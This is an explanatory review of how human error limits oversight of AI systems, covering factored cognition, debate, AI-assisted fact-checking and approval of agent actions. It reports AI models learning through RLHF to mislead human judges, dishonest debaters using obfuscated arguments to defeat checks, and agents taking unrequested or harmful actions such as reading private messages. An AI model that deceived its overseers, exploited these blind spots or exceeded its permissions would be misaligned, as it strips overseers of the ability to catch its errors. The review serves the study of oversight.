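A command that only Ann flagged now has a 76% chance of being dangerous, so her flag outweighs the other two votes. A command that Ben and Cal flagged but Ann didn't has only a 30% chance. After another round, these probabilities become 86% and 19%.

Weighting the votes changes nothing when all workers are equally accurate and make both kinds of error equally often, and positive and negative items are equally common. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) studied when a simple majority is the best possible method. Weighting helps more when workers differ in their error rates or make one kind of error more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated such workers, with three labels per item. In a mix of expert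 and mediocre workers, a simple majority was right on 85.4% of items and the Dawid–Skene method on 88.7%. In another simulation, where most workers missed positive items more often than they raised false alarms, the figures were 79.4% and 88.1%.

The method fails when workers share mistakes, because it assumes that they err independently once the true label is fixed. If Ben and Cal consulted the same chatbot, their answers would match and the calculation would rate them as highly accurate. Ann would appear unreliable whenever she correctly disagreed with them, and her vote would count for less. On such items, weighting votes can produce more errors than taking a simple majority. The accuracy estimates are also poor for workers who have labeled only a few items.

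Trustworthy reference answers reduce this risk. Snow and colleagues measured each worker's errors against expert labels instead of the majority, then weighted the votes in the same way. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence questions and 3.4 points on the order of events. They also cite a 2004 review by Albert and Dodd, who found shortcomings in several models that work without reference answers and stressed the importance of having such answers. Even with good reference answers, weighting can't correct an item that every worker gets wrong in the same way, unless their errors are so predictable that their answers indicate the opposite label.

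## What happens when a large judgment is divided into small ones?

If an answer depends on 100 steps, and each step has a 3% chance of being wrong, there is a 95% chance that at least one step is wrong. Settling hard questions by dividing them into easy ones therefore requires a way to deal with these errors, and researchers haven't found a reliable one in the few experiments with people. In the most complete experiment, from 2020, combining small judgments gave the right verdict on 69% of claims about film reviews, and only after the researchers had fitted the method of combining them to the data.

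### The hope, and the arithmetic against it

Factored cognition is the hope that reasoning can be divided as well as manufacturing can, where an engineer can design an electric car's battery without understanding its steering. Ought (2018), a US nonprofit that ran most of the early experiments with people, wanted to split hard questions into small pieces that individuals could supervise without knowing "the big picture". If this worked, people could oversee an AI system on questions too large for any one of them. Small pieces also make practical training data, because a developer can collect thousands of examples of people doing ten-minute tasks but not ten-year ones.

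Suppose that a task has *n* steps, each step has an error rate of *e*, and errors are independent. Then

P(at least one step is wrong) = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Error rate per step | At least one error in 25 steps | At least one error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 3% | 53% | 95% |
| 5% | 72% | 99.4% |

If the answer is right only when every step is right, these are also the chances of a wrong answer. (A chain of yes-or-no links is slightly more forgiving, because a second slip can undo the first.)

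Spreadsheets are a real example, because one formula often uses the result of another. Panko plots the chance of a wrong final figure when 25 or 100 cells depend on one another. At 3.9% per cell, the average error rate in laboratory studies, the chance is 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. He compares this with 85 spreadsheets in actual use. Auditors inspected each one for several days and found errors in 94% of them.

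The match is less close than it looks. Panko's list doesn't separate errors that changed the final figure from those that didn't, and companies may be more willing to pay for an audit of a spreadsheet they already distrust. Real spreadsheets can also be much longer than 100 cells. The 9,120 spreadsheets in a collection from Enron, the failed energy company, average about 2,200 formulas each, though many of those formulas are probably copies.

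Errors probably also cluster, since one misunderstanding can spoil several cells in the same spreadsheet, so the formula overestimates the chance of at least one error. If errors were independent and affected 3.9% of cells, between 63% and 86% of spreadsheets with 25 to 50 cells should contain at least one. In Panko's early list of experiments, where most spreadsheets were about that size, only 51% did.

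### Dividing a task can also prevent errors

The arithmetic also applies to someone who does the whole task alone. A person who adds up ten prices has to do the additions whether or not anyone has split the task into parts. The useful comparison is between the error rates per step with and without the split.

In *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015), 110 people each did one of three tasks both whole and in parts: adding up a ten-item receipt, sorting seven lines of text, or transcribing 30 seconds of speech. In the divided receipt task, participants saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. Splitting the work took longer overall but reduced errors in all three tasks. In the paper's statistical model, the share of wrong receipt totals fell from about 10% to about 5%. An error rate of 5% over ten additions works out to about 0.5% per addition, which is below Panko's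 usual range of 1% to 5% for simple actions.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that splitting the tasks made people write down what they would otherwise have held in their heads. But these tasks were easy to split, because the right way to divide them was known in advance and the same person did every part, so no context got lost between people. Factored cognition usually has neither advantage.

### Passing work between strangers

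Ought's early experiments show how much longer a question can take when it is divided. In late 2018, groups of 7 to 10 people met online for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They split each question into subquestions, and in most sessions each person had 90 seconds per piece. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice. It also concluded that the 90-second limit had made people frantic, and that limiting how much text each person could read would work better.

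In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a looser arrangement from the same months. They recruited 103 programmers to work on 40 mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to a stranger. The programmers solved four of the puzzles in a total of 48 hours of work.

That sounds worse than it is, because the average puzzle received only about 72 minutes of work, and one of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans note that they made no rigorous comparison and that the players might have improved with experience. How the relays failed is more informative than the score. One participant recalled sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read the problem and the earlier attempts. In the longest relay, which passed through 41 people, a mistake in how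 one line of code recorded the first digit of a number survived to the end because nobody had enough time to understand the program and find it.

In 2019, Ought switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge had to choose between two answers to a question about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts had read all of it, and one of them was trying to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions, and each question started a new game in which a new judge decided which expert's reply to believe.

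These games grew very large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought then had the experts agree on one branch to dispute and concede the rest. It also found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or picked the wrong answer by accident, so it planned to give each piece to several people and let them vote. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

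### Ought's test with film reviews

The next experiment was simpler and produced results. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought fixed the arguments in advance and had people judge the steps.

An expert on Ought's staff read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about the film, for example that it takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. In either case, the expert then argued that the claim was true. In the deepest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, and quotes from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine each step.

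Each judge saw one step without the rest of the argument or the review. Judges at the bottom of an argument tree estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotes, and judges at the top estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were. Ought analyzed 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. It also tested shallower versions, some with quotes but no subclaims and others with no argument at all.

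Ought used two settings to turn the probabilities into a verdict. One determined which of the several judgments on a step to use, such as the lowest or the middle one. The other was a threshold that this judgment had to exceed. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it required *precision*, the share of accepted claims that are true, to be above 80%. Among the settings that met this requirement, it chose those with the highest *recall*, the share of true claims that are accepted.

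| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Ought chose these settings separately for each row after seeing the data, which can inflate accuracy, as the first row shows. Judges in that row saw only the claim, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they were right on only 20 of 51 claims, yet the fitted settings gave an accuracy of 55%. For the deepest trees, three other settings that Ought reports gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%.

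The sample is also small, at 49 claims, so an accuracy of 69% has a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 80%, even before allowing for the fitting. The 91% precision comes from only 11 accepted claims. The experiment also doesn't show that splitting an argument further helps. The gap between the last two rows could easily be chance, and judges at the top of the deepest trees could see more text than judges in the shallower version.

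The results do show that the steps carried some information. For the weakest step in each deep tree, Ought looked at the estimate that a quarter of judges fell below. That estimate was under 25% in nine trees for false claims and in only one for a true claim.

### Why the method rejected true claims

Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed, which it called a "weakest-link" rule. The rule makes sense logically, since one invalid step can ruin an argument. But a true claim then has to survive every judge's mistakes. If an argument has four sound steps, and judges wrongly doubt each one 15% of the time, the chance that all four pass is

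0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.52

so the rule rejects 48% of sound arguments. With ten steps it would reject 80%. False claims have the opposite advantage for the overseer, because judges only need to reject one step, and they may reject the argument for the wrong reason.

The fitted settings made the rule even stricter by taking nearly the lowest judgment on each step and requiring it to be above 23%. The deepest trees had about four steps and 32 judgments each, so one judge with strong doubts could usually cause the whole argument to be rejected. The rule rejected false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

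Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they gave most false claims more than a 50% chance of being true. Ought had expected combining judgments to smooth out occasional errors, but simply averaging them would have let more false claims through. The strict setting compensated for the judges' tendency to believe false claims, but it lowered recall.

### Where the mistakes came from

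Ought examined individual trees under a more moderate setting, which accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, judges had failed to notice that part of the claim lacked evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none addressed whether the politics were what the reviewer wanted people to see. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history.

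Spreadsheet inspectors and journal reviewers have the same trouble noticing omissions. The second expert couldn't easily help, because a rebuttal had to be a quote from the review, and it is hard to show that something is missing by quoting what is there.

Steps that were still too complex contributed to eight of the nine errors, often the same ones. Judges had to weigh quotes against counter-quotes and consider fine points of wording. Some quotes also meant something different in context. For example, an expert supported the claim that a film was about high-school activists with quotes that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

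The judges were less to blame for the rejected true claims. In eight of the 12 cases, the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to the error, for example by writing an ambiguous claim or choosing weak evidence. In other cases, the review implied something over several paragraphs without saying it in any one sentence. A judge who sees a few short quotes and doubts the claim may be responding correctly to them, but the combined verdict is still wrong, and a more careful judge wouldn't fix it.

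The flaws Ought listed suggest that other questions could be harder. Ought's employees chose claims that suited small trees, and they knew what the experiment was for.

### Smaller steps, more judges and better rebuttals

Ought proposed several remedies but hadn't tested them. The most natural is to make the steps smaller. However, if judges get a step wrong 15% of the time, splitting it into three helps only if they get each part wrong less than about 5% of the time. The results for receipts in *Break It Down* suggest that such gains are possible for arithmetic. For film reviews, though, a smaller step may remove context that the judge needs.

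Redundancy looks much more powerful on paper. Suppose several independent judges vote on each step:

| Judges per step | Sound four-step arguments rejected, at 15% error per judge | 100-step tasks with a wrong step, at 3% error per judge |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 95% |
| Three | 22% | 23% |
| Five | 10% | 2.5% |

Having five judges vote on each step makes the 100-step task workable, though it takes 500 judgments. But errors that judges share still compound over steps, just as individual errors do. If 1% of steps mislead nearly everyone, a 100-step task has a 63% chance of containing at least one such step, however many judges vote. Many of Ought's false claims went undetected because most judges overlooked missing evidence, and voting doesn't fix errors that most judges make.

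The third remedy is to let the second expert write rebuttals supported by quotes, instead of only providing quotes. The expert could then say that no subclaim shows why the reviewer was glad. This is probably the most promising change because it directly addresses the most common cause of accepted false claims. But it also gives the judge one more claim to evaluate, and a dishonest expert could use a rebuttal to cast doubt on a sound step.

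### Tests with people since 2020

Two newer experiments divided judgments into steps but let people see more than their own piece. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, asked 233 people to judge ten factual claims with advice from an AI system that was right about seven of them. One claim said that a trade agreement was a treaty, that it extended the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization had joined it. Some participants judged each claim as a whole, while others checked every part against documents before judging it.

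People who judged each claim as a whole were right 71% of the time, and people who went step by step were right 66% of the time. A third group, who went step by step and also rated how useful each document was, were right 62% of the time and found the work more mentally demanding. The two step-by-step groups got 73% of the individual steps right.

He and colleagues conclude that the steps can help when the AI's advice is misleading. Their results for the three claims with bad advice don't show this clearly. Step-by-step checkers did better on two and worse on one, and both groups averaged 34%. Sorting the ten claims by whether they were true gives a clearer pattern:

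| Claims | Judged whole | Judged step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Five true claims | 75% right | 63% right |
| Five false claims | 66% right | 69% right |

People who checked the parts rejected more true claims and caught slightly more false ones, as the weakest-link rule would predict, although nobody had told them to apply that rule. This may be because checking three parts of a claim gives a person three chances to find something doubtful. Ten claims are too few to settle the matter.

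Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to split each question into about nine parts on average. The model answered the parts, sent the ones it was unsure about to people, and then combined all the answers. They tested this on questions where the model had low confidence, and compared the results with those of people who answered the same questions without help.

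Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on *QuALITY*'s reading questions, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on factual questions that require a web search, but fell by 42 on GPQA's science questions. These figures come from 122 questions across eight sources, so one question can change a result by several points. They also reflect the model's performance as much as people's. On *QuALITY*, people received only 0.5% of the parts, so nearly all of the gain must have come from the model. The paper is inconsistent about whether people could see the model's answers, which makes it harder to tell how independent their judgments were.

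The most instructive result is that dividing the judgment did not help on three sets of questions about deception. When asked to divide up a conversation in which an AI might be hiding something, the model split it by topic. It turned a conversation about gardening into a series of questions about gardening, none of which concerned whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People could have answered all of them correctly without getting any closer to knowing whether the AI was hiding something.

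### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In all these experiments, a careful person with enough context could in principle find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe arguments where this fails. They had people debate physics problems in front of judges who knew little physics, with one debater defending a wrong answer. The dishonest debaters found they could build a long argument in which almost every step was true and neither side knew which step was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

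They show how to build such an argument in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks some statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first assertion is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is wrong, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater then defends each assertion with two more, built in the same way from new uncertain statements. Now there are four assertions, and still only one is wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and each has less than a 0.1% chance of being the wrong one.

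An honest opponent may be certain that F is false and still be unable to point to the flaw. Checking 20 steps at random would find it only 2% of the time. Checking every step is little better if the checkers make ordinary mistakes. A person who wrongly doubts 3% of sound steps would flag about 31 steps in this argument besides the false one, and about 31 in an honest argument of the same length. Five independent votes per step would remove nearly all the false flags, but that takes more than 5,000 judgments, and the debater can double that number by adding another round.

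Careless judges weren't the cause, because after early trouble with inattentive online workers, Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test. The harder problem was that in some honest arguments, a judge had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. The researchers thought this was probably unreasonable to expect. People's error rates on questions that require interpretation are far above 1%.

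A judge can't safely reject such arguments for being long and depending on every step, because honest arguments can look the same. An expert often knows an answer through experience and has to construct a much longer justification for someone without it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this gap could be vast for AI. A calculation that is short in a form an AI system can check may become so long in a form people can check that the AI could never write it out. The honest debater then can't present the full argument, and a dishonest one can always claim that there is an error in the part nobody has seen.

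It is unclear how common the problem would be in practice. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. An honest debater might sometimes persuade the judge that the opponent's approach is suspicious, for example when the opponent offers a supposed proof that a large number has no factors. Still, the physics debates show that people can produce obfuscated arguments in ordinary language, so it isn't safe to assume that a skilled opponent will always find the flaw.

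Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a divided argument if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion could be wrong only if many of its steps were. Robust arguments are much easier for human judges to assess. Suppose that a wrong conclusion would require at least 10% of the steps to be false, and that judges miss 40% of false steps and wrongly flag 3% of true ones. In a random sample of 300 steps, they would flag about 9 if every step were true and at least 26 or so if the conclusion were wrong. The judges' mistakes don't hide that difference, and longer arguments don't need a larger sample. A weakest-link rule, which rejects an argument at the first flag, would reject both the sound argument and the wrong one.

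## How do error rates change when an AI wrote or argued for the answer?

People who see an AI system's answer before giving their own usually make fewer mistakes overall, because the AI is usually right. But in most experiments, this help raised people's accuracy mainly where the AI was right, and some kinds of help made them less accurate where it was wrong. Miss rates measured on human work may therefore underestimate how often people miss errors in AI output, particularly if a developer trained the AI to win human approval.

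### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

The raters who help train AI models reward answers that look right, so training tends to remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* applies this argument to AI agents that do safety research, and predicts that the agents' mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

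Training could raise the share of errors that reviewers miss, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 80 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers miss 24 of the 100 errors. Now suppose training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it. That leaves 8 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, of which reviewers miss about 14. The miss rate has risen from 24% to 57%, so anyone who measured it before training would greatly overestimate the share of remaining errors that reviewers catch. But reviewers miss fewer errors in total, about 14 per 1,000 answers instead of 24.

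In this example, selection raises the miss rate without making the output more dangerous. The output becomes more dangerous if training also creates subtle errors, for instance by rewarding a model for sounding certain when it has no good answer.

In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues found signs of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems from before and after its training on human feedback. The training didn't make the model more accurate, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Since the model gave at least as many wrong answers as before, people missed more errors in total, which is worse than selection alone would produce. The judges had only 3 to 10 minutes per answer, so people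 with more time might have caught more errors.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also gives reasons why people might miss errors in AI research even if the AI wasn't trained for approval. AI agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it carefully. If ten papers by agents share one hidden assumption, a reviewer who treats them as independent will be too confident in the conclusion, even if each paper is sound on its own terms.

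These are mostly arguments rather than measurements, and the paper acknowledges that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. Unfamiliar mistakes could be easier to notice than familiar ones, just as proofreaders catch a non-word like "ther" more easily than a wrong word like "love" for "live".

### Checking figures "according to the AI"

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables and judged whether the figure suggested for each was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions.

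The detection rate depended on what a worker had to understand to see the error:

- a figure with a mistake in its digits: 82%
- a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions: about 77%
- a figure that broke the definitions given in the instructions: 31%

A worker who saw one error of each kind, including a figure from the wrong year and one from the wrong category, would miss about a third of them. That is no worse than the 40% of errors that spreadsheet inspectors miss without AI. But the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate, because no group did the task without them.

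The workers did not accept every suggestion. One suggestion was correct, but recognizing this required knowing a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favorable view missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though they raised fewer false alarms than the skeptics. The workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the more favorable half. An ordinary project would recruit people like them, so its reviewers may trust AI more than its organizers would like. Beck and colleagues also warn that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people do, may overlook errors when they evaluate AI systems.

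Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the rest, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. If missed errors are the main worry, one group could judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, as Beck and colleagues recommend.

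Offering a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Half of the workers could earn an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate them. Workers who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were about as likely to miss later errors as those who saw three correct ones.

### Evidence and verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared showing human reviewers an AI fact-checker's sources, its reasoning, its verdict or all three. The fact-checker searched the web for evidence on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. It rated 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual crowd workers got 75.1% right.

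The fact-checker's confidence helped identify the sentences that people could judge more accurately than it did. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Sending just these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff after seeing which values worked best, so the true gain is probably slightly smaller.

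They then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The results for the 280 uncertain sentences include these:

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
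| Two opposing cases from the AI | No clear change | No clear change |

Overall, people who saw the search results and quotes were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people with no help. No other form of help produced a significant gain. The full output helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly canceled out. The verdict alone had no clear harmful effect, but people relied on it too much when it was shown with the AI's reasoning or confidence.

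The figures for people with no help are slightly inconsistent, since 71.3% and 61.5% would average about 67% on these sentences, not 69.3%. The gain from evidence may therefore be smaller than the table implies.

When people who saw the evidence judged the uncertain sentences, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because these people could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with a more practiced group, individuals working without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and the fullest display lowered their accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that a project has to keep adjusting the help it gives as its reviewers improve.

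A wider test was less encouraging. Xu and colleagues, whose attempt to split questions into parts had mixed results, also tried combining whole answers from people and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on questions covering general knowledge, fact-finding, long texts and deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, a majority vote of people 49.9%, and the best combination 69.3%. The study was far too small to tell whether the gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone was real.

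People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better answer would have raised the model's accuracy by nearly nine points. The combination gained about a twentieth of that because the model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet people did slightly better than the model on one set of these questions (83.3% right compared with 81.7%). An overseer who consults people only when the AI is unsure could therefore leave them out where they would help most.

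Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, on the questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

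### When trusting the AI looks like oversight

Several papers since 2022 have reported that AI help improves human judgment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who could question a chatbot did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. Results for debate are mixed. In a 2022 experiment, a single round of arguments didn't help readers. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two experts and 74% after hearing from one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported in 2024 that human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between AI models, compared with 60% without help.

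*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) questions what some of these gains show, based on a reanalysis of the chatbot conversations from the 2022 experiment. On factual questions, people who answered correctly sent fewer messages (4.5 on average) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6), and those who sent none did best. If cross-examining the chatbot had exposed its errors, longer conversations might have led to better answers. The paper suggests that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the chatbot.

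This strategy can beat both the person and the AI. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of questions and guesses among four options on the rest, and an AI is right on 70% of questions, including 70% of those the person doesn't know. The person alone gets 47.5% right. If the person copies the AI on every unknown question, the pair gets

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

or 79%, without the person having judged any of the AI's arguments. If the AI improves to 95%, the pair gets 96.5%, and the person adds only 1.5 points. On questions that nobody but the AI can answer, the person adds nothing.

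The message counts are only indirect evidence for this strategy, because people probably ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern also didn't appear for questions about long stories, where people had five minutes and couldn't have known the answers beforehand.

#### Two new experiments

Recchia and colleagues then tested whether simple forms of help let people do better than the AI alone. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right significantly less often, 69% of the time. Those who also saw its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the model alone.

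People had much more time in the main experiment. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

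People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people who accepted all its answers without research would have done at least as well. Experts judged that only 39% of the list's points would lead a nonexpert towards the errors, which may explain why it was of little use.

After their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as support for its answer.

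That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a search turns up contrary evidence for 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Someone who finds no such evidence should raise their confidence from 75% to 82%, and someone who finds some should lower it to 43%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall to 66%. In the experiment it rose, so people must have misjudged the evidence or found evidence that was itself misleading.

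Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and whatever caused its errors may also have misled people searching the web. Everyone saw the AI's answer before starting their research, so the experiment can't show how often people would have been wrong without it.

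#### What to compare against

The debate experiments of 2023 and 2024 compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted the adviser would have been right only half the time. It is much harder to beat the accuracy a judge would get by trusting a model that chooses its own answer and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had done this with human judges and a leading model. Jain and colleagues did beat their AI fact-checker, but they used people only on the cases where its confidence was low.

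There is still a case for testing judges with the tougher adviser, which gives bad advice half the time. An AI system trying to deceive its overseers might be right on ordinary questions and wrong on the few that matter, and this test shows whether judges can resist bad advice on those few. The other design measures whether a method improves on the AI's typical answers.

In both cases, people's overall accuracy can improve even as they miss more of the AI's errors, which is the result that matters for oversight. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and showing people its verdict raises their accuracy from 75% to 90% when it is right but lowers it from 60% to 40% when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy improves from 73.5% to 85%, but they miss 60% of the AI's errors instead of 40%.

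### Approving an agent's actions

The people in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They refused about 17% early in their sessions but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit is a likely cause, although the people who got through 50 requests may also have been those who approved things quickly from the start.

Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Also requiring human approval would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%, because people refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the checker let through (5%). They refused 15% of the commands it blocked. Anthropic published these results when it made the checker the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in the comparison.

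The company's data from real use also favor the automatic checker over manual approval. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. This evidence is weaker because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

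People seem to engage more when an AI asks them about something they have a view on. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they caught an error, but the contrast suggests that they at least read the plans.

In a small experiment with everyday tasks, people were much more discerning than Anthropic's testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of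 the others.

The job was easier than approving commands in Claude Code because the requests were in plain language, the whole study took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were ones participants should have refused. Some of the approvals were hardly mistakes. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Without that item, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%.

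Yan compared this arrangement with two others:

| Arrangement | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when a person was asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AI allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

When an AI filtered the actions, seven of the ten requests that reached a person were for unrequested actions. The people who saw these requests did no better than the group that approved everything, which suggests that rarity isn't the main reason people miss bad requests.

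The people who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this. Yan added participants only to this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

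Outside experiments, people adjust how closely they watch an agent. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said this depended on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, the time they had and how tired they were. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Stepping in only when something looks wrong avoids the long run of routine approvals that seems to wear people down. It also makes the miss rate harder to measure, because a user who doesn't notice a problem makes no decision that can be counted.

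## How many human errors can an oversight scheme tolerate?

How many errors an oversight scheme can tolerate depends on how it uses the human judgments and on whether the AI system can learn where the errors are. If a conclusion depends on 100 judgments that must all be right, each judgment can be wrong only about once in 10,000 times, or the conclusion will fail more than 1% of the time. A model trained on human labels can often tolerate one wrong label in five, as long as the errors are random.

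### When every step has to be right

Suppose a scheme has *n* necessary steps and may fail with probability *F* in total. If errors are independent,

allowed error rate per step = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/n)

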